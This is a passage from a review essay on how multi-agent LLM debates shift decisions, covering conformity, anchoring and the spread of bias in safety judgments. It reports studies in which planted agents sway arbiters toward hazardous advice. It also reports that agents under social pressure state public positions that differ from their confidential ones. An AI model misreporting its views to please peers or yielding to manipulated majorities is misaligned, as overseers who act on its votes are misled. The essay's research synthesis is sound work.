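The early commitment mattered most. When Mao and colleagues removed one step at a time, adoption under an unsafe majority was 5% with the complete system, 4% without the filter and 16% without the commitment. The complete system's adoption rate was 2% in the main results, so differences of a few points mean little.

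The 16% is also the study's best evidence that social cues mattered. Without the early commitment, the arbiter read the unsafe agents' arguments with the social cues filtered out, and it adopted the hazardous advice far less often than in ordinary debate, where the rate was 100%. This suggests that the arguments alone were not very persuasive. However, the arbiter's standard instructions also tell it to disregard how many agents hold a view, their seniority and their confidence, so the filter may not account for the whole reduction.

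The remedy's success is unsurprising, because the arbiter never adopted the hazardous advice when it read the evidence alone, and binding it to that reading mostly restores the answer it would have given without a debate. A harder test would use questions that the arbiter gets wrong at first and the other agents get right. Making the first answer difficult to overturn could then preserve the arbiter's mistake, whether it was too cautious or too permissive.

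### Numbers, better arguments and longer ones

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) separate some of these influences in a simpler setting. One agent reads answers from five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then decides. The experimenters secretly instruct zero to five of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The study includes only one exchange, so it doesn't test what happens over several rounds.

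The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy. The questions about race describe people without giving enough information to answer, so the correct response is that one can't tell. An agent that answers wrongly has chosen an unfounded response over a cautious one.

| Deciding model and questions | 0 planted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions about race | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
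| o4-mini, questions about race | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, science and mathematics | 54% | 51% | 48% | 41% | 29% | 20% |

o4-mini is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before answering, and this didn't protect it. On the questions about race, both models withstood one or two planted peers and gave way once the planted peers were in the majority.

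Ko and colleagues compare this to Asch's conformity experiments. But an agent that doesn't know about the sabotage has good reason to follow a majority. Suppose each of five independent peers is right half the time on a question with ten options, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. If three choose one answer and two choose another, the majority's answer is nine times as likely to be right as the minority's. The planted peers always agreed on the same wrong answer, which honest peers would rarely do. The experimenters also told the deciding agent to base its answer on the other agents' responses, so some of the conformity was obedience to instructions.

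Ko and colleagues' tests of what they call perceived expertise may be better evidence for arguments than for social cues. They kept the number of planted peers at three and changed the model that wrote the wrong answers, without telling the deciding agent. When the deciding agent was Qwen2.5 7B, replacing 7B peers with Qwen2.5 14B peers cut its accuracy from 30% to 23% on a set of difficult academic questions, and from 46% to 28% on judging whether a request needed an outside tool. The number of peers and the wrong answer stayed the same and no peer had a title, so the better-written reasons must have made the difference. The deciding agent might infer expertise from good writing, but persuasive-arguments theory predicts the same result without that inference.

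Length had a less consistent effect. When a single planted peer expanded its reason from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about ten points on questions about race and gender that the text answered. Accuracy hardly changed on those the text left open, and it fell by at most a point on the academic questions. A longer message can contain more arguments and also look more authoritative, so this test doesn't support one theory over the other.

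Ko and colleagues also had three planted peers adopt different styles. Qwen2.5 14B lost accuracy on the academic questions when the peers presented themselves as experienced and trustworthy or claimed to have data, while Qwen2.5 7B was largely unaffected. The larger model may have been better at detecting the claims.

### Removing names and audiences

A stricter test of social influence would show an agent the same arguments and change only what it knows about their source. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried this in *When Identity Skews Debate* with five open models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5 32B. In their standard debates, each agent saw its own previous answer and one peer's answer, with labels showing which was which. In the anonymous version, it saw both answers without the labels.

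When the two answers disagreed, the researchers recorded how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They model the difference as

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] ÷ total weight

Here b is how strongly the agent already favored each answer, and w is the weight it gives to an answer because of who wrote it. The total covers all possible answers. Since the agents are copies of one model, b should be the same on average for the agent's own answer and its peer's, so the b terms should cancel over many disagreements. Any remaining gap comes from the labels and should disappear when the labels are removed.

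With labels, Qwen2.5 32B agents answering medical exam questions adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept their own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Removing the labels reduced the tendency to favor the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The labels had a larger effect in the second round than in the first, so this deference may build up over a debate.

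The labeled and anonymous versions also differed in how the answers were ordered. The order was random in the anonymous version, but in the labeled version the agent's own answer always came first and the peer's came last, just before the instruction to give an "updated response". Part of the apparent deference could therefore come from the model favoring whichever answer it read last, or interpreting "updated" as "changed".

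Hiding the labels made the debates more sensible. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B agents became 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. But overall accuracy across the benchmarks barely changed.

Choi and colleagues found no special deference to experts. When agents disagreed with a peer playing a doctor, they adopted its answer 52% of the time, compared with 64% for a peer playing a general assistant. SafeConflict-Bias did find an authority effect, but its prompts instructed the other agents to defer. The standard prompt in Choi and colleagues' paper doesn't mention a peer's role, so the agents may not have known which peer was the doctor. The sample may also have been tiny, because 12 out of 23 and 9 out of 14 would give exactly the reported rates.

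*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) varied who would see an agent's answer while keeping the arguments the same. Pairs of agents running on the same model spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave its position twice, once in a confidential answer hidden from its partner and once in public. It had the same role and had read the same discussion both times.

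When the agents had no special relationship, the targeted agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of turns. When the experimenters gave that agent a reason to please its partner, such as depending on it for sponsorship or funding, the figure rose to 39.9%. The extra text wasn't responsible for the rise, because adding background that supported the agent's own assigned view produced a figure of only 0.5%. Under pressure, the figure varied widely among the ten models. It was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 63% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

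Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential answer as the model's real belief. A model trained on many stories about office politics may be writing what a junior colleague would confide. But in a system that acts on agents' public votes, an agent that objects only in confidence has still approved the decision. Developers could reduce this problem by hiding each agent's vote from the others.

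The experiments of Choi and Ghaffarizadeh and their colleagues are the best evidence that social cues can move models without any change in the arguments. They don't support social-comparison theory in particular, because the agents moved toward a peer, a majority or a powerful colleague, and none of the experiments shows them trying to outdo anyone in a direction the group admires. Conformity of this kind would make a group more cautious or more permissive depending on which side had the numbers and status.

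### A shrinking pool of facts

Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that discussion will leave each member with more arguments than they started with. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts stay in the discussion long enough for that to happen. They used GPT-5 to break 710 disputed moral stories from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements. GPT-5 also marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change a reader's judgment. Human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were critical.

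For each news story, four agents each received some of the facts and an assigned answer to a yes-or-no question about the story. They wrote opening posts and then discussed the question for three rounds. The table shows the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's post when every agent could read all the others' posts.

| Model | Opening posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
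|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

GPT-4.1 agents lost the largest share of the critical facts in the news stories, a little over 72%, when they could read only their neighbors' posts in a chain or a branching tree. Repeatedly rewriting the same opinion doesn't explain most of the loss. Agents that revised their posts three times without reading anyone else's lost 19% of the facts, compared with 68% in the full discussion.

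The pool grows at first. A news story had 8.2 critical facts on average. Each agent started with 3.8 of them and saw nearly all 8.2 after reading the opening posts. But after two rounds, the four GPT-4.1 agents' posts together contained only about 3.6, fewer than a typical agent had started with. The theory could explain a shift in the first round, when most of what an agent reads is new to it. It could not easily explain shifts in later rounds, unless the agents were inventing reasons that weren't on the list of facts, which the study didn't track.

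Some of this loss comes from the procedure. In each round, agents saw the question, their own last post and the others' last posts, and wrote a single paragraph. They didn't see the original facts again, so a fact that nobody repeated was lost, though a person might have remembered it. Fewer facts should be lost when agents can reread the original request each round, as they can in many debates about whether to refuse it.

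The facts that disappeared tended to be more specific than those that survived. In safety decisions, the lost facts could include the precautions and exceptions that distinguish a reasonable request from a dangerous one. The effect on caution would depend on which details were lost. Losing the fact that a chemist works in a licensed laboratory would encourage refusal, while losing a warning about toxic fumes would encourage approval.

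Wan and colleagues also planted one agent with false information in the news discussions. After three rounds with GPT-4.1, 59% of the groups' final outputs contained the false information. By contrast, a lone unsafe advocate never prevailed against four others in SafeConflict-Bias. It is easier to get a group to repeat a falsehood than to act on it, but access to the evidence probably matters too, since the arbiter in SafeConflict-Bias could check the original passages.

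Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved much more disagreement but hardly affected how many facts survived. Agents can apparently keep or give up their positions with much the same facts in front of them, which counts against the idea that arguments alone drive convergence. But the evidence doesn't favor social cues alone either. Ko and colleagues found that better-written reasons had a clear effect, and in Liu and colleagues' earlier test of added instructions, appeals to conformity and to new arguments had effects of similar size.

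Neither theory accounts for the answer the model would have given without discussion, which may also influence the outcome. Wan and colleagues asked each model the same questions directly and compared its answers with the final majority in the discussions. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of story and whose messages each agent could read. They conclude that discussion pulls agents back toward the model's existing preferences, even when the agents start with assigned positions on both sides.

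The lower figures only weakly support that conclusion, because two unrelated sets of answers that were each 70% yes would match in 58% of cases by chance. The figures near 76% are stronger evidence, but the direct answer and the discussion could also agree because the facts of a story favor the same answer in both. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need to know each model's preference beforehand and test whether groups move toward it from different starting points.

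## How discussion moves agents toward the model's own prior

Persuasive-arguments theory and social-comparison theory both attribute changes of opinion to what group members learn from one another. Unlike members of human groups, agents built on the same language model also share trained tendencies that affect every answer they give. They may start with different answers because of chance, assigned roles or different documents, and then move toward the model's prior, the answer it favors. This explanation predicts the frequent match between final majorities and direct answers in Wan and colleagues' discussions.

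If discussion moves agents toward the model's own prior, deliberation has no general drift toward caution or permissiveness. The same procedure would make one model stricter and another more lenient, or make a single model stricter about some requests and more lenient about others.

### Why averaging alone keeps a group within its starting range

Researchers had equations for how opinions spread through groups long before language models existed. In the simplest one, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, people move part of the way toward those they listen to. Let x be the probability that an agent refuses a request, y the average of that probability among the agents it reads, and ε a number between 0 and 1. After one round, the agent's probability is

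new x = x + ε(y − x)

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added loyalty to one's first opinion, x₀:

new x = λ[x + ε(y − x)] + (1 − λ)x₀

Here λ measures how open the agent is to influence. When λ is 1, the rule is the same as DeGroot's, and when λ is 0, the agent always keeps its first opinion.

Suppose three agents first refuse with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Under DeGroot's rule, each agent's new probability is a weighted average of numbers between 0.3 and 0.5, so it also lies in that range. The same is true in every later round. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule also includes the agent's initial probability, x₀, in the average, but x₀ is in that range too. Under either rule, then, no agent can become more cautious than the most cautious agent was at the start, or more permissive than the most permissive one was.

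The group's average may not move. If three agents in a ring each read one neighbor, with ε at 0.5, the 0.3 agent reads the 0.5 agent and moves to 0.40, the 0.4 agent moves to 0.35, and the 0.5 agent moves to 0.45. The average is still 0.40. The average can shift if some agents have more readers than others, but only toward opinions that an agent in the group already held.

### Adding a hidden anchor

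Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real debates often leave the starting range. They account for this with a constant pull toward a fixed point b, which they call the agent's anchor:

new x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x)

Here α is the strength of the pull toward neighbors, and β is the strength of the pull toward the anchor. The rule becomes DeGroot's if β is 0, and Friedkin and Johnsen's if the anchor is the agent's own first opinion. Unlike in those two models, the anchor can also lie outside the range of first answers.

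The table applies the three rules to the ring of agents that start at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The refusal probabilities and anchors are invented for illustration. The β of 0.34 is the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated for one of their models from medical diagnoses, and nobody has measured β for refusals.

| Average probability of refusing | First answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
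| DeGroot, or Friedkin and Johnsen | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Anchor at 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Anchor at 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Each round closes 34% of the remaining distance to the anchor, so the movement is fastest at the start. With the anchor at 0.8, the average answer exceeds 0.5, the highest of the first answers, after one round. If the agents decide by majority vote and their answers are otherwise independent, the chance that the group refuses rises from 35% to about 77% over the three rounds. With the anchor at 0.1 and the same first answers, procedure and number of rounds, that chance falls to about 9%.

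The neighbors don't contribute to this drift, because the pulls between agents cancel out around the ring and the average moves by β(b − x) whatever the value of α. Three copies of the model that repeatedly revised their own answers without reading each other's would drift just as far on average, so a comparison with and without peer text, like Bertalanič and Fortuna's, would show no difference.

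### Ninety medical debates

To test the idea, Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. Each agent picked its top five candidates from 42 diseases and stated a probability for each. It then revised its answer over five rounds, each time reading its own last answer and one neighbor's. They ran ten cases three times on each of three models, for a total of 90 debates.

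In one debate among Llama-3.1-70B agents, the agents started with nearly the same probabilities, and their probability for COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. No average of their starting probabilities could produce that increase. Across all the Llama debates, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the range of the agents' starting probabilities 77% of the time, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. The gap between models depends on that cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.02, probabilities left the starting range in about three-quarters of debates for all three models.

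A rule with an adjustable anchor for every agent always fits past debates better than one without. Pokharel and Dantu therefore estimated the parameters from two repeats of a case and used them to predict the changes in the third. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average change, and a negative score means worse.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin and Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases the anchor rule predicted best |
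|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The anchor rule clearly helped with Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. It did not improve average fit for Qwen3-32B, and it failed badly for gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from only one model.

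They also estimated nearly the same β for all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, and concluded that the pull is equally strong in each but only Llama's anchors lie far from its first answers. Random fluctuation could produce similar estimates. If an agent's stated probability bounces around a fixed level, lower values tend to follow unusually high ones, and the fitting procedure registers this as a pull toward that level. For gpt-oss-20b, the uncertainty range for an agent's β included zero 87% of the time. Even for Llama it did so 46% of the time, partly because one debate supplies only five changes from which to estimate β.

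It is also unclear what the anchor represents. Pokharel and Dantu interpret it as the model's internal belief, but the agents had no assigned positions, so their first answers were already the model's direct answers. If the anchor were the model's prior in the ordinary sense, it should have been close to those answers and caused little drift. For Llama, the anchor was well outside the range of the first answers in 92% of debates.

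Agents could also produce the same pattern by growing more certain of whatever diagnosis they have just defended. Qian found a similar effect in Qwen3.8-27B, whose probability for its eventual choice doubled once the prompt included its own first answer. In a safety debate, growing certainty would strengthen whichever way a group already leaned, whereas a pull toward the model's own prior would move every group to the same position. Pokharel and Dantu's repeats can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three repeats of a case start from the same question and usually from similar answers.

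The anchor, whatever it is, isn't the correct diagnosis. Llama's agents moved the most, but they ranked the correct diagnosis first at the end of 43% of debates, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

The case for a pull toward the model's prior is stronger when experimenters assign starting positions that the model would not have chosen. For example, Ohagi's GPT-4 agents started out evenly divided on AI rights, and nearly all of them came to oppose those rights. Agents in a practical safety debate more often start from their own first answers, so a pull toward the prior gives less reason to expect drift.

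### Debate as a fair game

*Debate or Vote* reaches the opposite conclusion mathematically, by treating an agent's opinion as a running tally of votes for each answer. Suppose five agents each begin with a tally of 4 for refusing and 6 for complying, so each refuses with probability 40%. Every agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its tally. On average, two of the five answers will be refusals, so the expected tally is 6 for refusing and 9 for complying, which still gives a 40% probability of refusing.

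Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but the best forecast of tomorrow's total is today's. The probability of refusing can still change a lot within a single debate. If all five agents happen to refuse, their tallies become 9 to 6 and the probability rises to 60%. If none do, it drops to 27%. Two debates about the same request can therefore end far apart, although the average over a thousand debates stays at 40%. A researcher who ran only a handful could easily mistake this chance variation for drift.

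The proof is about the probability of a correct answer, but the same math applies to the probability of a refusal. The proof also covers a single agent that reads only its own previous answers, so the theory predicts no average drift from self-refinement either.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that all the agents start with the same tally, read everyone's answers, and give each answer the same weight. It also assumes that the reasons in the messages have no effect. If agents gave refusals double weight, perhaps because they were trained to take any objection seriously, the expected tally after one round would be 8 for refusing and 9 for complying, and the probability of refusing would rise from 40% to 47%. Giving compliance double weight would lower that probability.

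One experiment in *Debate or Vote* kept any correct answer once an agent had given it, but let agents revise wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-7B agents, accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. This isn't a usable method because the program has to know the right answers. But a safety system could easily have a similar asymmetry. If any agent's refusal is final but approvals can be reconsidered, the group will become more cautious with every round, even if no agent is biased.

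The proof can also fail when agents read only some of the others. In a line of three agents, the middle agent reads both of the others, while each end agent reads only the middle one. Their tallies soon differ, and we can then expect an agent's opinion to move toward its neighbors'. This makes individual opinions more predictable but doesn't favor either side in advance.

The data fit the theory only loosely. *Debate or Vote* describes average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, which is fair for most of its tests. On commonsense sentence completion, for example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 79.0% to 78.7% over five rounds. But on the 126 formal logic questions, the same model's accuracy fell in every round, from 49% to 40%.

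Unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence that discussion doesn't pull agents toward the model's prior. Such a pull raises accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong, and the two effects can cancel. Refusal rates have no such offset, so if a model's most likely response to borderline requests is to refuse, the same kind of debate that leaves exam scores unchanged could steadily raise the refusal rate.

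### When documents outweigh memory

Debating agents are often given documents, which can contradict what the model learned in training. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this conflict using factual questions, each paired with a passage that contained either the true answer or a false substitute, such as a census dated 1966 instead of 2006. In one set of debates, one agent defended the passage's answer, another defended the answer the model gave from memory, and a judge decided between them.

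Each cell gives the accuracy of the final answer with a true passage, then with an altered one. The last column is for a single model that read the passage and a few worked examples and answered without debate.

| Model | Debate, 1 round | Debate, 5 rounds | No debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37% / 24% | 90% / 17% | 99% / 9% |
| GPT-4o | 70% / 57% | 96% / 45% | 99% / 42% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 56% / 26% | 97% / 21% | 100% / 16% |
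| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 62% / 50% | 99% / 25% | 99% / 43% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 57% / 36% | 93% / 26% | 99% / 10% |

After one round, judges often favored the model's memory. After five rounds, they mostly trusted the passage, which helped when it was true and hurt when it was false. Most of this change happened by the third round. All five models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

This is a movement away from the prior if "prior" means what the model remembers. But the last column suggests that the debates still moved toward the model's own answer, in the sense of what it would say alone with the passage in its prompt. For every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, the judge's verdicts were closer to that answer after five rounds than after one. The first round had made judges unusually suspicious of the passage, and later rounds reduced that suspicion.

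The debaters' roles may have contributed. The agent defending the passage can quote it, while its opponent can only repeat what it remembers, so the defender probably gains more from extra turns. Zhou and colleagues recorded the judge's verdicts, so their result doesn't show that the debaters changed their minds.

In a safety decision, the direction of drift would depend on whether the documents contain reassurances or warnings. A reassuring letter could make an arbiter increasingly permissive as the debate goes on, whether or not the letter is genuine.

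### Political drift and agreement

The clearest report of drift in one direction concerns politics. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. For political questions, each agent had a profile based on a real person and agreed or disagreed with a statement over eight rounds. The messages it received were sorted by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly agents. The four main models were all small: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In three of them, group opinion drifted to the right.

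El and colleagues suggest that discussion amplified biases in the underlying models. That may be right, but the larger camps in Piao and colleagues' GPT-3.5 simulations were on the left. Either these models have different priors or something besides the prior also influences the agents. To find out, researchers could ask each model for its opinion without assigning it a profile, then check whether groups move toward that opinion.

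The wording of the statements might also matter, because Cau and Pansanella found a drift toward agreement. One statement in *Physics of Agents* was "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". If many statements leaned right in this way, a tendency to agree would look like a move to the right.

This would be an anchor to a position on the answer scale, regardless of the issue. Researchers can detect it by running each debate twice, once with the statement reversed. Suppose agents drift toward 80% agreement with any statement. Groups discussing "this request is harmful" would end with 80% calling it harmful, and groups discussing "this request is harmless" would end with 20% calling it harmful. The average is 50%, which shows no lean on the issue. If agents tended toward caution, both versions would end with more than 50% calling the request harmful.

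On mathematics questions, the groups in the same study usually became more accurate. Agents with the correct answer influenced their neighbors more than agents with the wrong one, an unequal weighting that the martingale proof excludes. Each agent had seen the solution to a different problem, so they may have had more to teach one another than identical copies do.

### How a small lean becomes a consensus

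El and colleagues borrow a rule from the physics of magnets to predict each agent's next answer. The rule adds the influence of the agent's neighbors to a term for the agent's own predisposition, then converts the total into a probability. They scored predictions so that always predicting no change would earn 50%. On political statements, the rule scored around 50% for three of the four models when it used predispositions alone. Adding the neighbors' influence raised those scores to between 81% and 86%. The rule also scored about 82% on a mixed group of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its success is not limited to small models.

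Neighbors therefore seem to determine most individual changes of mind. A slight lean that all the agents share can still decide where the group ends up, as a simplified version of the rule shows:

probability of refusing = σ(Jm + g)

Here m is the share of the group that refuses minus the share that complies, J is the strength of conformity, and g is the lean that every agent shares. The function σ turns a number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. Suppose g is 0.1, so an agent on its own refuses about 52% of the time. The table shows where a large group settles if it starts evenly divided.

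| Strength of conformity (J) | Share refusing in the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 94% |

Raising conformity from none to moderate changes little, but raising it further turns a very slight lean into near-unanimity. When conformity is strong, the group can also settle on compliance even though its members lean toward refusing. With J at 3, a group that starts with most of its agents complying would settle at only 8% refusing.

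*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses a related theory to predict when this happens. Biased consensus should appear once conformity passes a critical level, which depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness in their answers. In the experiments, groups shifted to biased consensus in a way consistent with the theory, and the pattern also appeared in investment decisions and when models judged other models' answers. Sampling randomness was a key factor, so a developer who changes the temperature setting, which controls that randomness, could change a group's verdicts without changing the agents' opinions.

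Okawa also found that mixing different kinds of agents made the crossover more gradual. That helps, but it doesn't make agreement trustworthy. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate exam questions. When the three disagreed at first, they ended up unanimously wrong 24% of the time. In 82% of all the cases that ended in a wrong consensus, a statistical check of the agents' stated probabilities failed to narrow the options to a single answer, a warning sign that was not visible in the verdict.

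When a group conforms to its initial majority, it amplifies a lean its agents share, much as a vote does, and larger groups do so more reliably. If every agent refuses 52.5% of the time, refusals are the initial majority in 54% of groups of three and in 94% of groups of 1,001.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the effect in a naming game. Two agents at a time each pick one of two words, remembering their last five encounters, and gain points if they match. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate groups of any size. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups came to favor "African", and larger groups did so more reliably.

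| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Groups could also reverse their members' preference. Agents based on Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models started with almost identical preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his". Predicting what a group of copies will do therefore requires knowing both the model's direct answer and how it responds to each possible history of other agents' choices, because a model can react more strongly to one word than to the other.

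In a naming game, unlike a debate about whether to help with a request, agents earn points for matching, neither word is better, and no agent has to argue for its choice. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short justifications, bias still appeared in groups of neutral agents and still grew with group size, but they had not yet established whether reversals still occur. Debates also rarely involve more than a handful of agents, and in groups that small, chance still strongly influences the outcome. The size effect matters more for developers who test a safety procedure with three agents and then deploy it with a hundred, because a bias too weak to notice in the test could determine nearly every decision in deployment.

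## Shifts in risky choices

No published experiment appears to have repeated the original risky-shift study with language models, given deliberating agents the Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire, or had them choose between lotteries before and after a discussion. Liu and colleagues came closest to repeating a classic design, but they studied attitudes. In the investment debates in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, groups settled on a shared bias, which need not be a preference for risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which a group tries to avoid a shared disaster, but it tests cooperation. In *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), two GPT-4o-mini agents with opposing views of the economy can revise their investment positions after reading each other's. The program then averages the two positions, and the resulting strategy performed almost exactly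 like the average of the agents' separate strategies.

Lotteries would make a better test than the questionnaire. The questionnaire and its usual results have been in print for decades, so a model's training data may include how groups are expected to respond. Researchers can invent new lotteries and, before any discussion begins, use each lottery's average payoff as a neutral point for classifying choices as cautious or risky.

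Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence has to come from experiments in which agents take risks together for other reasons.

### Foraging in pairs

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chooses one of nine locations on a line that leads toward a predator. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. If the predator attacks, the player loses 10 points instead. Attacks are more likely further along the line, but players must learn the odds from experience. They face two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

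Agents played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the joint rounds, both members chose privately, and the midpoint of their choices, rounded up, became the pair's choice. They then saw each other's choices and shared the outcome. All agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an older model. Eight hundred had personas labeled "averse", "neutral" or "risky", and another 100 had no persona.

The table compares average choices in the last 60 solo rounds with those in the joint rounds. Higher numbers are riskier.

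| Pairs | Alone | With a partner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without personas | 4.26 | 4.01 | −0.25 |
| Two risky agents | 7.18 | 6.93 | −0.25 |
| Risky and neutral | 5.80 | 5.76 | −0.04 |
| Risky and averse | 5.21 | 5.67 | +0.46 |
| Averse and neutral | 3.72 | 4.14 | +0.42 |
| All agents with personas | 5.48 | 5.63 | +0.15 |
| Humans | 4.94 | 4.85 | −0.09 |

The pairs of risky agents are the clearest test of polarization, because both members had personas that favored the bolder option. Polarization would have raised their average above 7.18, but it fell by a quarter of a step. That is a small change, but it is more than three standard errors by a rough calculation from the reported spread, so it probably isn't chance.

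Across all the pairs with personas, the more cautious member moved toward risk and the bolder one toward caution. The cautious agents moved further, by 0.67 steps compared with 0.36 for the bold ones, so the agents' overall average shifted toward risk. Among humans, the bold member moved further, by 0.54 steps compared with 0.34 for the cautious one, so their average shifted toward caution.

The "averse" persona may explain why. Agents with this persona were told that the best choice was the one with the highest average payoff and that they should weigh gains and losses evenly, with no mention of avoiding risk. By that standard they played badly alone, earning 7.7 points a round when neutral agents earned 12.1 and risky agents 14.7. Their partners then led them further along the line, where the payoffs were better. An agent told to seek the highest average payoff should move once it learns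 this, whatever it thinks of its partner. All of the increase in the agents' average came from pairs with an averse member, so a different mix of personas could have reversed the overall result.

The rounding rule creates a small shift toward risk. Humans chose more cautiously with a partner than alone, but because the game rounded midpoints up, the average pair ended up at 5.06, riskier than the solo average of 4.94. Comparing only the joint decisions with the earlier individual ones would therefore suggest a shift toward risk. Pairs of risky agents ended up at 7.07, only 0.11 below their solo average. They knew about the rounding, so some may have chosen a lower number to compensate.

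### Convergence without persuasion

Regression to the mean could produce some of the convergence. Okada and colleagues labeled the members of each pair cautious or bold according to their solo choices, which partly reflect luck. Suppose two agents both tend to choose about 7, but one happens to average 6.6 alone and the other 7.4. If both return to 7 in the joint rounds, they will seem to have converged even if neither influenced the other. This is a serious problem for pairs with the same persona, whose solo averages typically differed by less than one step. It matters less for pairs of risky and averse agents, which started four steps apart because of their instructions.

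Learning might explain why pairs of risky agents became more cautious overall. Agents always played the joint rounds after the solo rounds, and each prompt contained the agent's full history. Predators had attacked the risky agents in 58% of their later solo rounds, so these agents might have retreated even without a partner. The experiment had no control group that played another 60 rounds alone, which would have tested this. Regression to the mean can't explain the shift, because the average includes both members of each pair and Okada and colleagues formed the pairs by persona, not by score.

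The round-by-round choices also suggest that partners had limited influence on the agents. Humans whose choices were far from their partner's tended to move closer on the next round, and they responded to the partner's latest move. The agents reacted to distance only about a fifth as strongly, and their response to the partner's latest move was indistinguishable from zero. Partners still had some influence, because when Okada and colleagues compared three models of how players choose, the one that gives weight to the partner's expected choice fitted best for 53% of agents and 68% of humans.

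The agents exchanged no messages, so the experiment can't show how discussion affects risk-taking. It resembles the condition in which Myers and colleagues let students reveal their answers without giving reasons. Social-comparison theory predicts that a bold agent that meets an equally bold partner will become bolder to stay ahead. The risky agents didn't become bolder, which counts against the theory for this model. This evidence is weak, because instructing an agent through its persona to prefer bold options may not make it want to be bolder than others.

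The experiment is more informative about diffusion of responsibility, the original explanation for the risky shift. After each joint round, the agents divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. Agents with personas split it equally 74% of the time. By that explanation, sharing the blame should have made them bolder, yet the pairs of risky agents became more cautious. In Caltech's article about the human study, *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, Garg suggests that alignment in a team may depend more on how people assign responsibility for failures than on how different they are. Among the agents, Okada and colleagues found no clear relationship between compromise and the tendency to claim more credit than blame after accounting for the distance between partners.

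### Poker tables and a simulated crisis

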